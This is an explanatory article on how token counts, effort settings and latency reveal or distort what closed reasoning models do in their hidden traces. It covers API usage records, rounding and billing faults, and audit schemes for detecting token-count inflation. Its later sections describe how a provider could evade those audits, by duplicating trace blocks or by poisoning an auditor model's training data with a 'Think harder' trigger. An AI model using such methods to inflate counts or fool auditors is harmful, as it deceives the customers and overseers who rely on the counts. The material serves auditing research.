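# Inferring hidden reasoning from token counts, latency and reasoning-effort settings

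## What closed reasoning models hide and what their interfaces still report

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A short common word is usually one token, while a rare word takes several. The model computes each token from all the text before it, including its own output. A reasoning model is a language model trained to take advantage of this by writing out its working, sometimes thousands of tokens long, before it answers. This working is called the reasoning trace, or raw chain of thought. The trace may show the model restating the question, trying an approach, finding a mistake and starting again.

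Anyone can read and even edit the reasoning trace of an open-weight model, whose parameters are public. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers of closed models withhold the trace, and their customers receive the answer and, at most, a shorter reasoning summary. But these companies charge for the trace by the token, so they report how many tokens it took. They also let customers request more or less reasoning, and customers can time the reply. Researchers and users treat token counts, effort settings and response times as indirect evidence about the hidden text, for instance to infer whether a model did more work on one question than on another or whether a provider has cut back on reasoning.

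### What comes back in place of the trace

The application programming interface (API) for these models returns more detail than a chat window does. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output but never shows them. Callers must request a summary of the reasoning, according to the June 2026 edition of OpenAI's guide *Reasoning models*. In the guide's sample reply, a model on a low effort setting answers that the capital of France is Paris, and its reasoning summary runs to more than seventy words, much of it about keeping the answer brief. Without a request for a summary, the caller sees almost nothing of the reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* shows a reply with a one-line joke and a reasoning item whose summary is empty.

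Anthropic calls reasoning "thinking" and gives it a separate block before the answer. In early 2025 the block held readable text, which Anthropic's first guide to the feature, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, presented as the model's internal reasoning itself. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the guide as of November 2026, no setting returns that reasoning. The caller can choose either a summary written by a different model or an empty block, which is the default on the newer Claude models. If a caller asks any of several recent models to repeat its reasoning in the answer, the reply may be a refusal labeled "reasoning_extraction".

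Even an empty block carries a signature, a long encrypted string that contains the full trace. The caller sends it back with the next message, and Anthropic's servers decrypt it so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. OpenAI has a similar field, `encrypted_content`, for callers who do not let the company store their conversations. In both cases the caller holds the whole trace but cannot read it. Anthropic asks callers not to interpret the signature, though some users have used its length to estimate the length of the trace.

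### A usage record, number by number

Each API reply also includes a usage record, the list of tokens that the provider has counted for billing. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* gives this example:

```
"usage": {
  "input_tokens": 25,
  "output_tokens": 348,
  "output_tokens_details": {
    "thinking_tokens": 312
  }
}
```

The 25 is the length of the request as the model received it, which can differ from what the caller typed. Anthropic inserts the thinking configuration and the effort level into the prompt. More generally, according to a note on Claude's usage fields in Glitch9's software kit, the counts will not match the visible text one to one, and even an empty reply has an output count above zero.

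The 348 tokens are everything the model generated, hidden and visible, and Anthropic bills for all of them. About nine tenths of them, 312, are reasoning. This count covers the trace as the model wrote it, so it stays the same whether the caller sees a summary or an empty block. According to Anthropic's Ruby library, it also includes the markers that open and close a reasoning block, so it slightly overstates the length of the trace's text. Subtracting it from the total leaves 36 tokens for the rest of the output, a figure Anthropic describes as approximate.

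The record doesn't show what the 312 tokens contain. A quick solution followed by three rounds of checking could produce the same count as a long mistaken attempt followed by a quick correction. If the reply has several blocks of reasoning, the record gives only their total. It also omits the effort setting and the elapsed time, so a researcher has to log both separately.

Anthropic's separate thinking count is fairly new. The company's Go library added support for it on 28 May 2026, according to an issue in the code repository of Braintrust, which makes software that logs calls to language models. A caller without that field would have only the 348.

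OpenAI's record has the same form. The sample in OpenAI's June guide lists 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 are reasoning tokens, leaving 162 for everything else. Google instead counts reasoning tokens separately from the visible answer. In *Có gì đó không đúng khi tính toán tokens_total khi call Gemini*, a post on Google's developer forum, hung_hoang_dinh reports that the total for two Gemini 2.5 models was much larger than prompt and completion tokens combined, and the thread attributes the gap to reasoning tokens. A comparison of "output tokens" across the three companies can therefore include reasoning tokens for the other two but leave them out for Google.

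### What a caller can set

An effort setting is a parameter with named levels, such as low, medium and high, that asks the model to reason less or more. A thinking budget is the number of tokens that the caller allows or requests for reasoning. The table below uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's own documentation for their settings, but relies on third-party documentation for Google's, namely OpenRouter's *Reasoning Tokens* and Nette's *Options and Reasoning Effort*. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and Nette is a PHP framework with a library that does the same.

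| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning count | `reasoning_tokens`, inside the output total | `thinking_tokens`, inside the output total | `thoughtsTokenCount`, outside the answer's count |
| Effort setting | none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh, max; each model accepts only some | low, medium, high, xhigh, max; some models lack the top levels | `thinkingLevel`: minimal, low, medium, high (Gemini 3) |
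| Thinking budget | no such setting | `budget_tokens`, at least 1,024; Claude 4.7 and later reject it | `thinkingBudget` (Gemini 2.5); Gemini 3 converts it into a level |
| Reasoning off | effort "none", on some models | "disabled", on some models | a budget of zero |

The options vary even among one company's models. GPT-6.1 Sol accepts effort levels from low to max and doesn't allow reasoning to be switched off, according to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, while OpenAI lists "none" among the levels for the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models also have a separate "pro" mode, which does more work at any given effort level, all of which is billed.

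On current Claude models, adaptive thinking has replaced the thinking budget. The model decides on each turn whether to reason and how much, and the effort setting influences that decision. According to Anthropic, Claude always thinks at max and xhigh effort, almost always thinks at high, and may skip thinking on simple requests at medium and low. A reply with no thinking block may therefore mean that the model chose not to reason, but there are other possible causes. If the caller switches thinking on or off in the middle of a turn, Anthropic's API disables thinking for that request without returning an error. On models that let the caller force a tool call, such as a search, the forced call also comes without a thinking block.

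The output cap is the only hard limit. It covers both reasoning and answer, and the model stops when it reaches it. OpenAI warns that this can happen before any visible text appears, so that the caller pays for reasoning and gets no answer, and it recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens when starting out. If the cap interrupts the reasoning, the reported count is only a lower bound on the reasoning the model would have written.

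### One word, several meanings

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the effort setting is closer to an instruction than to a fixed quantity of tokens. Anthropic's *Effort* calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and OpenAI's models likewise spend fewer tokens on simple tasks than on hard ones at the same setting. OpenAI defines effort as guidance on how much to think, whereas Anthropic applies it to every token in the reply, including visible text and tool calls.

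An effort level also doesn't mean the same thing on every model. Anthropic states that Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of thinking at a given level as Claude Sonnet 5. Defaults differ too. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high and Claude Opus 5.5 to medium, so a program that omits the setting and switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 drops a level, with no effort setting in the request to show the change.

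Intermediaries add a translation of their own. For models that accept only a budget, OpenRouter converts the effort level into a fixed share of the output cap: 95% for xhigh, 80% for high, 50% for medium, 20% for low and 10% for minimal. For Claude models its formula is

budget = max(min(output cap × share, 128,000), 1,024).

With a cap of 16,000 tokens, OpenRouter turns "high" into a budget of 12,800. If the cap rises to 64,000, perhaps only to leave room for a longer answer, "high" becomes 51,200. With a cap of 4,000, the formula gives 800 tokens for low and 400 for minimal, but the floor raises both to 1,024, so the two levels become identical. On Gemini 3 models, OpenRouter passes on the level's name instead, with xhigh reduced to high. Vercel's gateway, which does a similar job, translates effort by model and provider rather than using a universal percentage, and on some routes its "max"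 becomes xhigh. A study that uses such a service needs to record the value the provider received, which may differ from the one the study sent.

"Budget" is equally ambiguous. The 2025 guide to Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes `budget_tokens` as the maximum number of tokens for reasoning and, further down the page, as a target. Anthropic's *Extended thinking*, the September 2026 page for the models that still accept the parameter, describes it as a target, since use varies with the task and Claude may stop well short. Google treats budgets even more loosely. OpenRouter reports that when a caller sends a Gemini 3 model an exact budget, Google converts it to a level and determines token use internally, with no published token limits for each level.

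OpenAI uses "reasoning tokens" to mean tokens that it bills for but hides. OpenRouter also uses the term for reasoning text that many models return and the caller can read.

### What a caller can time

Most callers receive a reply as a stream and can record when each piece arrives. The usual measure is time to first token, the delay between sending a request and receiving the first visible piece of the answer. Claude's stream also lets a caller time the thinking block separately from the answer, because the block opens, delivers any summary text and then a signature, and closes before the answer begins. The reasoning token count arrives after the answer, near the end of the stream.

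The display setting also affects latency. Anthropic notes that with an empty thinking block the server skips streaming the reasoning and the answer starts sooner, at the same price, so two traces of equal length can produce different delays. OpenAI's advice for impatient users, to ask the model for a short visible preamble before it does the deeper reasoning, has a stronger effect. Time to first token then measures the wait for the preamble and excludes most of the reasoning.

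### From computation to reported number

All these figures sit at the far end of a chain:

computation inside the model → text of the trace → length of the trace → reported count, or measured delay

A hypothesis about deliberation concerns the left end, so anyone who tests it with a token count or a delay has to infer from right to left. Suppose the interface reports 312 reasoning tokens for one question and 624 for another. Concluding that the model deliberated twice as much on the second question requires an assumption at every arrow.

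Using a reasoning trace to infer a model's computation requires assuming that the trace records the work that produced the answer. A model performs a great deal of arithmetic for each token, and only the resulting token appears in the text. The trace could therefore omit some of the work behind an answer and include text that had no effect on it.

Using a trace's length in place of its text assumes that a longer trace means more deliberation of the kind the hypothesis concerns. But length also depends on how wordy training has made the model and on the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The same sentence can have different lengths in two models with different tokenizers.

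Delay can be used to estimate the length of hidden reasoning only if the model generates tokens at a steady, known speed and other sources of delay are small or constant. These include the network, any queue for a processor, prompt processing, and any summarizer.

Experiments that change the effort setting also assume that the setting changes only the amount of reasoning. According to Anthropic's documentation, the effort level goes into the prompt and also affects the visible text and tool calls, which counts against the simplest version of this assumption.

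The last assumption is that the reported count equals the length of the trace, meaning that the provider counts every token in the trace once and adds nothing. This assumption can fail, as in OpenAI's pro mode, where the company adds together all the model work behind an answer, so it is unclear how the total relates to any single trace. Callers ordinarily can't see the trace, so they can't check the count, which comes only from the company that bills them.

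## How accurate the reported token counts are

Callers who can't see a reasoning trace can still learn something about how a provider counts tokens by collecting enough counts. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, sent 12,920 requests to OpenAI's o3-mini for an experiment on social associations. Every reported reasoning count was a multiple of 64. Exact counts would be multiples of 64 in only about one of every 64 calls, so the counts reported for o3-mini can't have been the exact trace lengths.

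### Rounding to multiples of 64

Lee and Lai suggest hardware constraints or a setting particular to the model as the cause. They take it that the true count goes up to the next multiple:

reported count = 64 × ⌈trace length / 64⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. Traces of 24 and 63 tokens both come back as 64, so a difference of 39 tokens disappears. Traces of 64 and 65 tokens come back as 64 and 128, so a difference of one token turns into 64.

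The distortion is limited for a single pair of calls. If one reply reports 64 tokens and another 192, the first trace had between 1 and 64 tokens and the second between 129 and 192, so the true difference is between 65 and 191 tokens.

Most experiments compare averages over many calls, and averaging can cancel the rounding error if the trace lengths vary enough. In each of the three invented experiments in the table, condition B takes exactly 10 more tokens than condition A on average, and every length in the range is equally likely.

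| True lengths in A | True lengths in B | Average reported for A | Average reported for B | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 to 96 | 43 to 106 | 96 | 106 | 10 |
| 70 to 89 | 80 to 99 | 128 | 128 | 0 |
| 50 to 59 | 60 to 69 | 64 | 96 | 32 |

In the top row, the trace lengths cover 64 consecutive values. Adding 10 tokens pushes 10 of every 64 traces past a multiple of 64, which raises each of their reported counts by 64 and the average by 10. Both reported averages are 31.5 tokens too high, so the difference between them is still correct. In the middle row, no trace crosses a multiple of 64, so the reported difference is zero. In the bottom row, half of B's traces cross one, so the reported difference is 32 tokens instead of 10.

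Averaging over more calls reduces the error only in the top row. There the rounding error of a single count has a standard deviation of about 18 tokens, so over 1,000 calls it adds roughly 0.6 tokens of noise to the average. In the other two rows, the error would remain even after a million calls. It can distort ratios even when it preserves differences. For example, true averages of 100 and 200 would appear as about 131 and 231, so a doubling would look like an increase of about three quarters.

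Lee and Lai argue that the rounding barely affects their results because the effects were large and both conditions were rounded in the same way. The size of the effects is the stronger reason, because the rounding error can differ between conditions even under the same rule. It depends on where the trace lengths fall, and a model that only has to sort one name into one of two categories may write traces whose lengths all fall within one or two rounding steps. Lee and Lai also found the effect in two open-weight models that they ran themselves, so those token counts did not come from a provider.

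At least some newer models no longer seem to round reasoning counts to multiples of 64. The rounding was still there for o4-mini in 2025: *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes an example reply with 2,624 reasoning tokens, which is 41 × 64. In July 2026, Ben_B (2026) listed the reasoning counts for ten calls to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra in *Gpt-5.6*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. None is a multiple of 64, and seven are odd. The two smallest are 11 and 13, which the old rule would have rounded to 64. The sample record in OpenAI's June 2026 guide does show 1,024 reasoning tokens, or 16 × 64, but that sample may be older than the guide. A caller can test any other model with a few short requests, since a single count that is not a multiple of 64 shows that the rule doesn't apply.

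### Counts that follow different rules

Some discrepancies arise because providers count completion tokens differently. xAI uses the same field names as OpenAI, `reasoning_tokens` and `completion_tokens`, but leaves reasoning tokens out of the completion total, as Google does, according to tests of Grok 3 Mini that the developer Saplin describes in *Grok 3 API*. A reply with 300 reasoning tokens and a 20-token answer would have a completion total of 320 from OpenAI and 20 from xAI. Two software libraries that Saplin used, litellm and AG2, passed on xAI's figure without adjusting it.

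A reported count of zero can be wrong. In *Why are reasoning_tokens for openai/gpt-oss-120b-maas always returned as 0?*, a question on Google's developer forum, a user posted two complete replies from November 2025 by gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that Google hosts. The user had asked the same question at low and at high effort, and Google returned the reasoning text along with each answer. The reasoning was five words long at low effort and several hundred words long at high effort, but the reasoning token count was zero both times. Anyone who relied on that count would have wrongly concluded that the effort setting made no difference. The thread contains no reply from Google.

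A reported count of zero can also be correct. According to the documentation for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, GPT-5.6 models may do no reasoning on an easy prompt, even at higher effort levels. Some replies have no reasoning count, because whether the record includes one depends on the endpoint and the model, according to OpenAI's *Reviewing API usage and costs*. A program that stores a missing count as zero makes it look the same as a real zero.

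### A chess move that cost 466,818 tokens

Ben_B runs ChessBench, a site where language models play chess against each other, so nearly every reply is a single move. On 11 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra replied "d1d4", and the usage record listed 21,064 reasoning tokens and 466,818 output tokens. The output total should have been only a few tokens more than the reasoning count, to cover the move. It was also more than three times the request's output cap of 128,000 tokens, though the reply was marked complete.

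With the help of another user, dogleg, Ben_B worked out a likely cause. GPT-5.6 returns long reasoning in pieces of about 512 tokens each. The counter seems to add the running total each time a piece ends, when it should add only the new piece, and then to add the correct total once more at the end:

reported output = visible tokens + R + (C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₖ)

R is the reasoning token count, k is the number of pieces and each C is the running total after one piece. For equal pieces, the sum in brackets is R × (k + 1) / 2. One of dogleg's calls to GPT-5.6 Luna had 3,624 reasoning tokens in seven pieces and a four-character answer. The formula gives 4 + 3,624 + 14,496 = 18,124, which matches what the API returned. The median error was 2.6% across 710 of Ben_B's own calls.

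The formula doesn't show which of the two numbers is wrong, but another of dogleg's calls suggests it is the output total. That call had a cap of 16,384 tokens and stopped there, with a reasoning count of exactly 16,384 and an output total of 273,250. If the model had generated 273,250 tokens, the cap would have stopped it much earlier. Ben_B's timings also suggest that the output total is wrong, and the reasoning count seems accurate here. The output total for the worst call implies about 2,000 tokens per second for 226 seconds, while the reasoning counts imply between 60 and 92 tokens per second for all 715 timed calls.

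OpenAI also charged for the inflated total. Ben_B multiplied the reported totals by OpenAI's prices, and the results matched the billing page to a tenth of a cent. Ben_B estimates that about $284 of a $320 bill was overcharge. Another user sent the same request to GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol with a cap of 4,096 tokens. Both used all 4,096 on reasoning, but the output total was 4,096 for GPT-5.5 and 18,586 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the charges were about $0.12 and $0.56.

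All of this comes from users. An OpenAI staff member asked for the request identifiers and passed the case to a specialist team. A later reply said that the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had "made some improvements", but didn't confirm the miscount or its cause. In late August another user's post, *GPT-5.6 charged me way beyond max possible tokens*, reported a $250 charge for one query and described the earlier complaint as still unresolved. The arithmetic is correct and other users have reproduced it, so the fault is hard to doubt, but users have only inferred its cause.

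The fault matters because many researchers use the output total as a stand-in for the reasoning count when a provider doesn't report one separately. Lee and Lai did this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which was reasonable because the answers were one or two tokens long. The same method would have given badly wrong counts on GPT-5.6. The running totals add up faster as traces get longer, so 2,048 reasoning tokens are reported as about 7,200 and 4,096 as about 22,500, and a model that reasoned twice as long would appear to have reasoned about three times as long.

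### Auditing a count without seeing the trace

Ben_B could find the fault because the record contradicted itself. If a provider raised the reasoning count and the output total together, no contradiction would appear. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which argues for auditing, calls this naive inflation. It uses the term adaptive inflation when the provider pads the trace with copied or irrelevant text, so that the extra tokens exist but don't contribute to the answer. The term also covers a provider slipping in an instruction to think in as many steps as possible, which makes the model generate the surplus itself.

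Providers have a large incentive to overstate reasoning token counts because hidden reasoning makes up most of the bill. In one study, o1 produced about 39 reasoning tokens for each answer token, and o4-mini about 25. The researchers also tried to check reported counts by predicting how long a trace should be, but small neural networks got within 25% of the true length on only 20% to 29% of DeepSeek-R1 traces, depending on the subject.

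Much of the same team built CoIn, short for Counting the Invisible (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which relies on the provider's cooperation and a third-party auditor that both sides trust. The provider cuts the trace into blocks of, for example, 256 tokens. It then computes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, for each token and each block, using a model the auditor chooses. A token's embedding and its block's embedding, joined end to end, form the token's fingerprint.

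The provider then hashes each fingerprint, turning it into a short string that changes completely if the input changes at all. It hashes these strings in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single string, the root, is left. Once the auditor receives the root, the provider can't add, remove or alter a token without changing the root.

In CoIn, a user who doubts a bill picks some blocks at random and about a tenth of the tokens in each. The provider hands over the fingerprints of those tokens and the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root of the hash tree, and the auditor recomputes the root from them. A trace of 4,096 tokens requires 12 neighbouring hashes per token. This check catches a provider that bills for 4,096 tokens but has only 1,000. It would not catch padding, so CoIn adds two small neural networks that score whether the sampled tokens fit their block and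 whether the block fits the answer. If the scores are too low, the user draws another block. If the provider fails on every block, the auditor flags the bill and the user can ask to see the reasoning.

Sun and colleagues tested CoIn on public DeepSeek-R1 traces that they had padded themselves. With three fabricated tokens for every real one, CoIn detected up to 94.7% of padded traces on average. Detection fell to 84.3% when the padding was drawn from the model's own prompt, trace or answer. It was 40.1% when only 10% of tokens were forged, as a cautious cheat might do. On untouched traces, the network that compares blocks with the answer raised false alarms 12.1% of the time, and the network that compares tokens with their block did so 17.1% of the time. Sun and colleagues suspect that parts of genuine traces look like padding because they have nothing to do with reaching the answer.

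PALACE, the method in Wang and colleagues' paper on length estimation, needs no hash tree and no access to the trace during an audit. It predicts the trace length from the prompt and the answer alone. The provider first releases a set of prompts with their traces and answers, and Wang and colleagues train a small language model on data of this kind to guess the length. They then refine it for each subject by reinforcement learning, with a reward of

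max(0, 1 − |predicted − true| / true)

so a guess of 1,500 for a trace of 2,000 earns 0.75. In an audit, a separate classifier picks the version for the right subject, the model makes its guess, and PALACE flags the reply if the reported count lies too far from it. Many flags, or a large gap when all the counts are added up, would suggest inflation. These are the results for a predictor built on Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about three billion parameters:

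| Kind of question | Predictions within 33% of the truth | Average error | Error in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 87.3% | 17.8% | 6.3% |
| Mathematics | 62.4% | 30.6% | 6.7% |
| Coding | 59.9% | 34.8% | 5.6% |
| Medicine | 59.1% | 34.1% | 13.6% |

Outside general questions, the predictor is off by more than a third on about four traces in ten. A flag on one reply is therefore weak evidence, because a provider reporting honest counts would often be flagged. Totals are more useful. With an error of around 6%, an auditor could detect a doubling but not a 5% overcharge. A crude network that saw only the lengths of the prompt and the answer did better on totals, with errors of 1% to 2%, although it was off by 87% on the average mathematics question. Wang and colleagues attribute its accuracy on totals to memorizing the data set's averages. If so, it would help only an auditor whose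 users ask the same mix of questions.

### How a dishonest provider could pass

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, attacked both methods from the position of a provider that wants to overcharge. They objected that each audit checks a proxy using evidence the provider supplies. CoIn's hash tree proves that the provider hasn't changed the trace since committing to it, but not that the model generated the trace.

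The easiest attack on CoIn is to copy blocks of the honest trace and insert them again. A copy fits the answer as well as the original, so the relevance scores don't fall. Random copying let Hoque and colleagues inflate the count by 550% on average without detection. Repeatedly inserting the entire trace raised this to 1,469%, which would turn an honest $100 bill for reasoning into one of about $1,569. CoIn as published doesn't reject duplicate blocks, an obvious precaution that an auditor could add. But adding a few stray tokens to each copy gives it a new hash that gets past this check, and the whole-trace attack still reached 687% with this change.

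Hoque and colleagues attacked PALACE through its training data. They inserted the phrase "Think harder" at the start of the answer in 5.2% of the training examples and attached inflated lengths to those examples. Afterwards, whenever the phrase appeared in an answer, the predicted length rose by 247% on average, and a provider could overbill by the same amount without standing out. Public or independent training data would prevent this, but the provider could still use a cheap model to rewrite its answers in a longer style, which raised the predictions by 30% and also adds to the visible part of the bill.

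Showing users the trace doesn't fully solve the problem either, since several token sequences can spell the same text. Velasco and colleagues designed a statistical test for this situation, which compares each reported count with an estimate from the visible text and accumulates the evidence over many replies. Hoque and colleagues evaded it by adding 10,000 tokens to every tenth reply and subtracting 41 from each of the others, for a net overcharge of 50.85% over 1,000 replies. But judging by these figures, an honest trace in the test averaged about 1,900 tokens, so anyone who compared one of the inflated bills with its text would notice.

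Some defenses make cheating harder. If the CoIn auditor picks its scoring network only after the provider has committed to a trace, the share of fabricated blocks that pass falls from 73% to at most 28%. For a conclusive check, Hoque and colleagues turn to trusted hardware, a sealed part of a processor that could count tokens and sign a receipt. That would be enough for visible text. With hidden reasoning, a provider could feed padding into the sealed counter and get a valid receipt, so the receipt would also have to cover the model's computation. They discuss such systems but don't build one, and they leave the cost of running them at scale as an open problem.

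### What providers could do and what they have done

These papers show that a closed provider could inflate its token counts by a large factor and that no existing audit would reliably detect it. None of them audits a live closed service or documents a provider cheating. CoIn and PALACE use traces from open-weight models, and Hoque and colleagues ran their attacks on the published audits with public data.

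The evidence about real services, by contrast, consists of faults that users found, and these run in both directions. The output totals for GPT-5.6 were far too high, while the reasoning count for gpt-oss-120b on Google's servers was zero when it should have been positive. Providers do sometimes acknowledge overcharging. In *Sudden Cost Spike with gemini-3-flash-preview Despite Decreased Usage (April 2026)* (2026), another thread on Google's forum, what appear to be Google staff write that billing corrections are in progress and that a billing cap failed. They don't give a cause, so the case may have nothing to do with token counts. An overcharge that any customer can spot by comparing two fields of the same record looks much more like a bug than a deliberate act.

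For studying a model's reasoning, whether the error is constant matters more than whether it is intentional. If a provider billed 20% too many tokens on every call, a comparison between two prompts on the same model would still give the right ratio, although a comparison with another company's model would not. An intermittent error is much worse. According to Ben_B's logs, the output totals reported for o3 went from correct to inflated on every call within four minutes on 29 May 2026, with no change to the requests. A researcher who had logged only those totals would have seen the model's apparent reasoning jump, and might well have concluded that OpenAI had changed the model.

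## What token counts show when they are recorded across ordinary tasks

The simplest way to use reasoning token counts is to give a model ordinary tasks, log the count for each reply, and compare the counts by task, prompt or outcome. Researchers began doing this soon after OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The method is easy to apply because it doesn't change how the model reasons. But tasks with long traces usually differ from tasks with short ones in other ways too, and this problem remains even if the counts are accurate.

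### Two early studies of o1

*A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested o1 on four benchmarks: HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents; Collie, which asks for text that obeys rules such as avoiding the word "is"; USACO, a programming contest; and AIME, a mathematics competition. Average token counts differed a lot between benchmarks and were higher for programming and mathematics. Within a benchmark, right and wrong answers had similar counts, and prompt length had no clear relation to reasoning length.

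It's uncertain what Wu and colleagues counted. They write that they "developed a rule to extract o1's reasoning tokens" but don't describe the rule, and they wouldn't have needed one to read the count from OpenAI's usage record. Their examples of o1's thinking are short paragraphs under headings such as "Examining the context", which look like the summaries ChatGPT displays. If the counts came from text like this, they measure the length of the summaries.

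Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* compares the reasoning text that models return with the tokens their providers bill. Open-weight models returned 3 to 3.4 characters per billed token, which is normal for complete text. OpenAI's models returned about 0.3, so their summaries may be much shorter than the full traces. If summaries don't grow in proportion to the trace, right and wrong answers could have summaries of similar length even when their traces differ. The paper also contradicts itself about AIME, describing o1's reasoning as relatively short in one passage and long in another. Its finding about right and wrong answers is therefore weak evidence.

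McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, used the token counts that OpenAI provided. They had previously found that language models do better on a task when the correct answer is probable text, even when probability is irrelevant to the task. They called this an "ember of autoregression", a leftover of training to predict the next word, and wanted to know whether o1 still had it.

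McCoy and colleagues gave o1 four tasks: decoding a simple cipher, decoding Pig Latin, swapping certain words with the words before them, and reversing a list. Some examples had a probable answer and others an improbable one. On the cipher, o1's accuracy was 92% for the most probable answers and 47% for the least probable. On all four tasks, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. The researchers had grouped the examples by the probability of the answer, independently of o1's performance, so the counts could have contradicted their prediction.

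They also compared common and rare versions of five tasks. In one, o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words (the common version) or the second letters (the rare version). It got 100% of the common acronyms and 99.9% of the rare ones right, but used far more tokens on the rare ones. The cipher task gave a similar result, with nearly equal accuracy but many more tokens for the rare version.

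The other three pairs had almost identical counts, though small differences could have disappeared if OpenAI rounded o1-preview's counts as it later did o3-mini's. One of these pairs was sorting a list into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order. When McCoy and colleagues made sorting harder by starting every word with the letter i, o1 was substantially more accurate at alphabetical order than at reverse order, so the similar counts on ordinary lists had not ruled out a difference in difficulty.

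The counts don't show why improbable answers take more tokens. McCoy and colleagues suggest that o1 may be worse at writing improbable text inside its trace, or may favor lines of reasoning that end in a probable answer. It's also possible that o1 decodes the message correctly at once and then rechecks it because the result looks odd.

### Whether the model reasoned at all

A token count can show whether a model did any hidden reasoning, but its reputation as a reasoning model can't. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models a sixty-problem exam in graduate-level microeconomics. In a pilot, when the request contained no reasoning setting, several models Akimitsu had labeled as capable of reasoning returned no hidden tokens, while a few others returned many thousands. OpenRouter's list of supported parameters was no more useful as a label, because it records whether a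 model accepts a reasoning setting, and almost every current model does.

Akimitsu therefore classified the models by whether they reasoned on a plain call. Seventeen reasoned by default, sixteen could reason but didn't, and five had no reasoning mode. GPT-5.4 was among the sixteen, but when Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) ran it at medium effort on human rights cases in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, it used thousands of reasoning tokens per case. Readers therefore can't tell whether a model was reasoning if a study reports only its name.

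A true zero also doesn't mean that the model answered without working through the problem. Akimitsu notes that Claude Opus models returned no hidden tokens but wrote out their steps in the visible answer. The count shows whether a model used the hidden channel, and Akimitsu describes it only in those terms.

A positive count is better evidence that a model reasoned than a reasoning summary is. When Raina and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 their plainest prompt, the summary was empty in half the cases, although the model averaged about 1,700 reasoning tokens. A reported zero is less reliable because of faults like the one that hid gpt-oss-120b's reasoning on Google's servers.

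### Which prompts draw more reasoning

Raina and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked it to write a legal assessment and predict whether the court had found a violation. One prompt described only the task, a second added four steps written by a legal expert, and a third added steps that the model had extracted from the court's official guide. Three senior law students scored how thoroughly each assessment covered the expected steps, on a scale up to 5.

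| Prompt | Reasoning tokens | Visible output tokens | Thoroughness | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 1,709 | 1,341 | 3.95 | 82% |
| Expert's steps | 2,016 | 963 | 4.45 | 77% |
| Steps from the guide | 3,550 | 1,230 | 4.22 | 77% |

The token averages cover the same 22 cases for every prompt, so harder cases can't explain why the guide prompt used twice as much reasoning as the plain one. The guide prompt also used 76% more reasoning tokens than the expert prompt, but the students rated its assessments slightly lower. The predictions are weak evidence of whether more reasoning helped, because always guessing "violation" would have been right 77% of the time, and the plain prompt was right in only one more case than that.

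The cause of the higher count is less clear. Raina and colleagues attribute it partly to a higher effort setting, but their appendix lists only medium effort for GPT-5.4. If the effort did differ, the comparison changed both the effort and the prompt. If it didn't, the prompt's content is the more likely cause. The guide's steps had the model consider many more factors than the expert's, including the speaker's role, the tone and reach of the statement and the severity of the sanction, so the longer trace might only reflect the longer list.

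### Why wrong answers often have longer traces

Several studies from 2026 found that wrong answers tend to use more tokens than right ones, contrary to Wu and colleagues. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) covers 25 models on a benchmark called CogniLoad, where wrong answers took 1.23 times as many tokens as right ones on average. GPT-5 used 11,856 tokens on wrong answers and 6,370 on right ones, a ratio of 1.86, and o3's ratio was 1.67. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports about 63,000 tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro's wrong answers and 24,700 for its right ones. The medical benchmark suite *Medmarks* (2026) found the same tendency in models of different sizes and from different developers.

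It's tempting to conclude that models talk themselves out of correct answers and that shorter reasoning would help. But difficulty alone can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones, and the length of its trace depends only on which group the question belongs to:

| Questions | Right | Wrong | Tokens for every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90 | 10 | 200 |
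| Hard | 30 | 70 | 1,000 |

The average for all wrong answers is

(10 × 200 + 70 × 1,000) / 80 = 900 tokens,

and the average for all right answers is

(90 × 200 + 30 × 1,000) / 120 = 400 tokens.

Among easy questions, and among hard ones, right and wrong answers have reasoning traces of exactly the same length. On average across all questions, wrong answers take more than twice as much reasoning, because most of them come from hard questions and most right answers come from easy ones. Difficulty is a confounder because it affects both the length of the trace and the chance of a wrong answer.

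Pooling easy and hard questions can even reverse the relationship between token count and correctness. Suppose that right answers to the hard questions took 1,100 tokens and wrong ones 900. The pooled averages would be about 810 tokens for wrong answers and 425 for right ones, so a researcher who saw only these averages would conclude that long reasoning goes with failure, even though it went with success on the hard questions.

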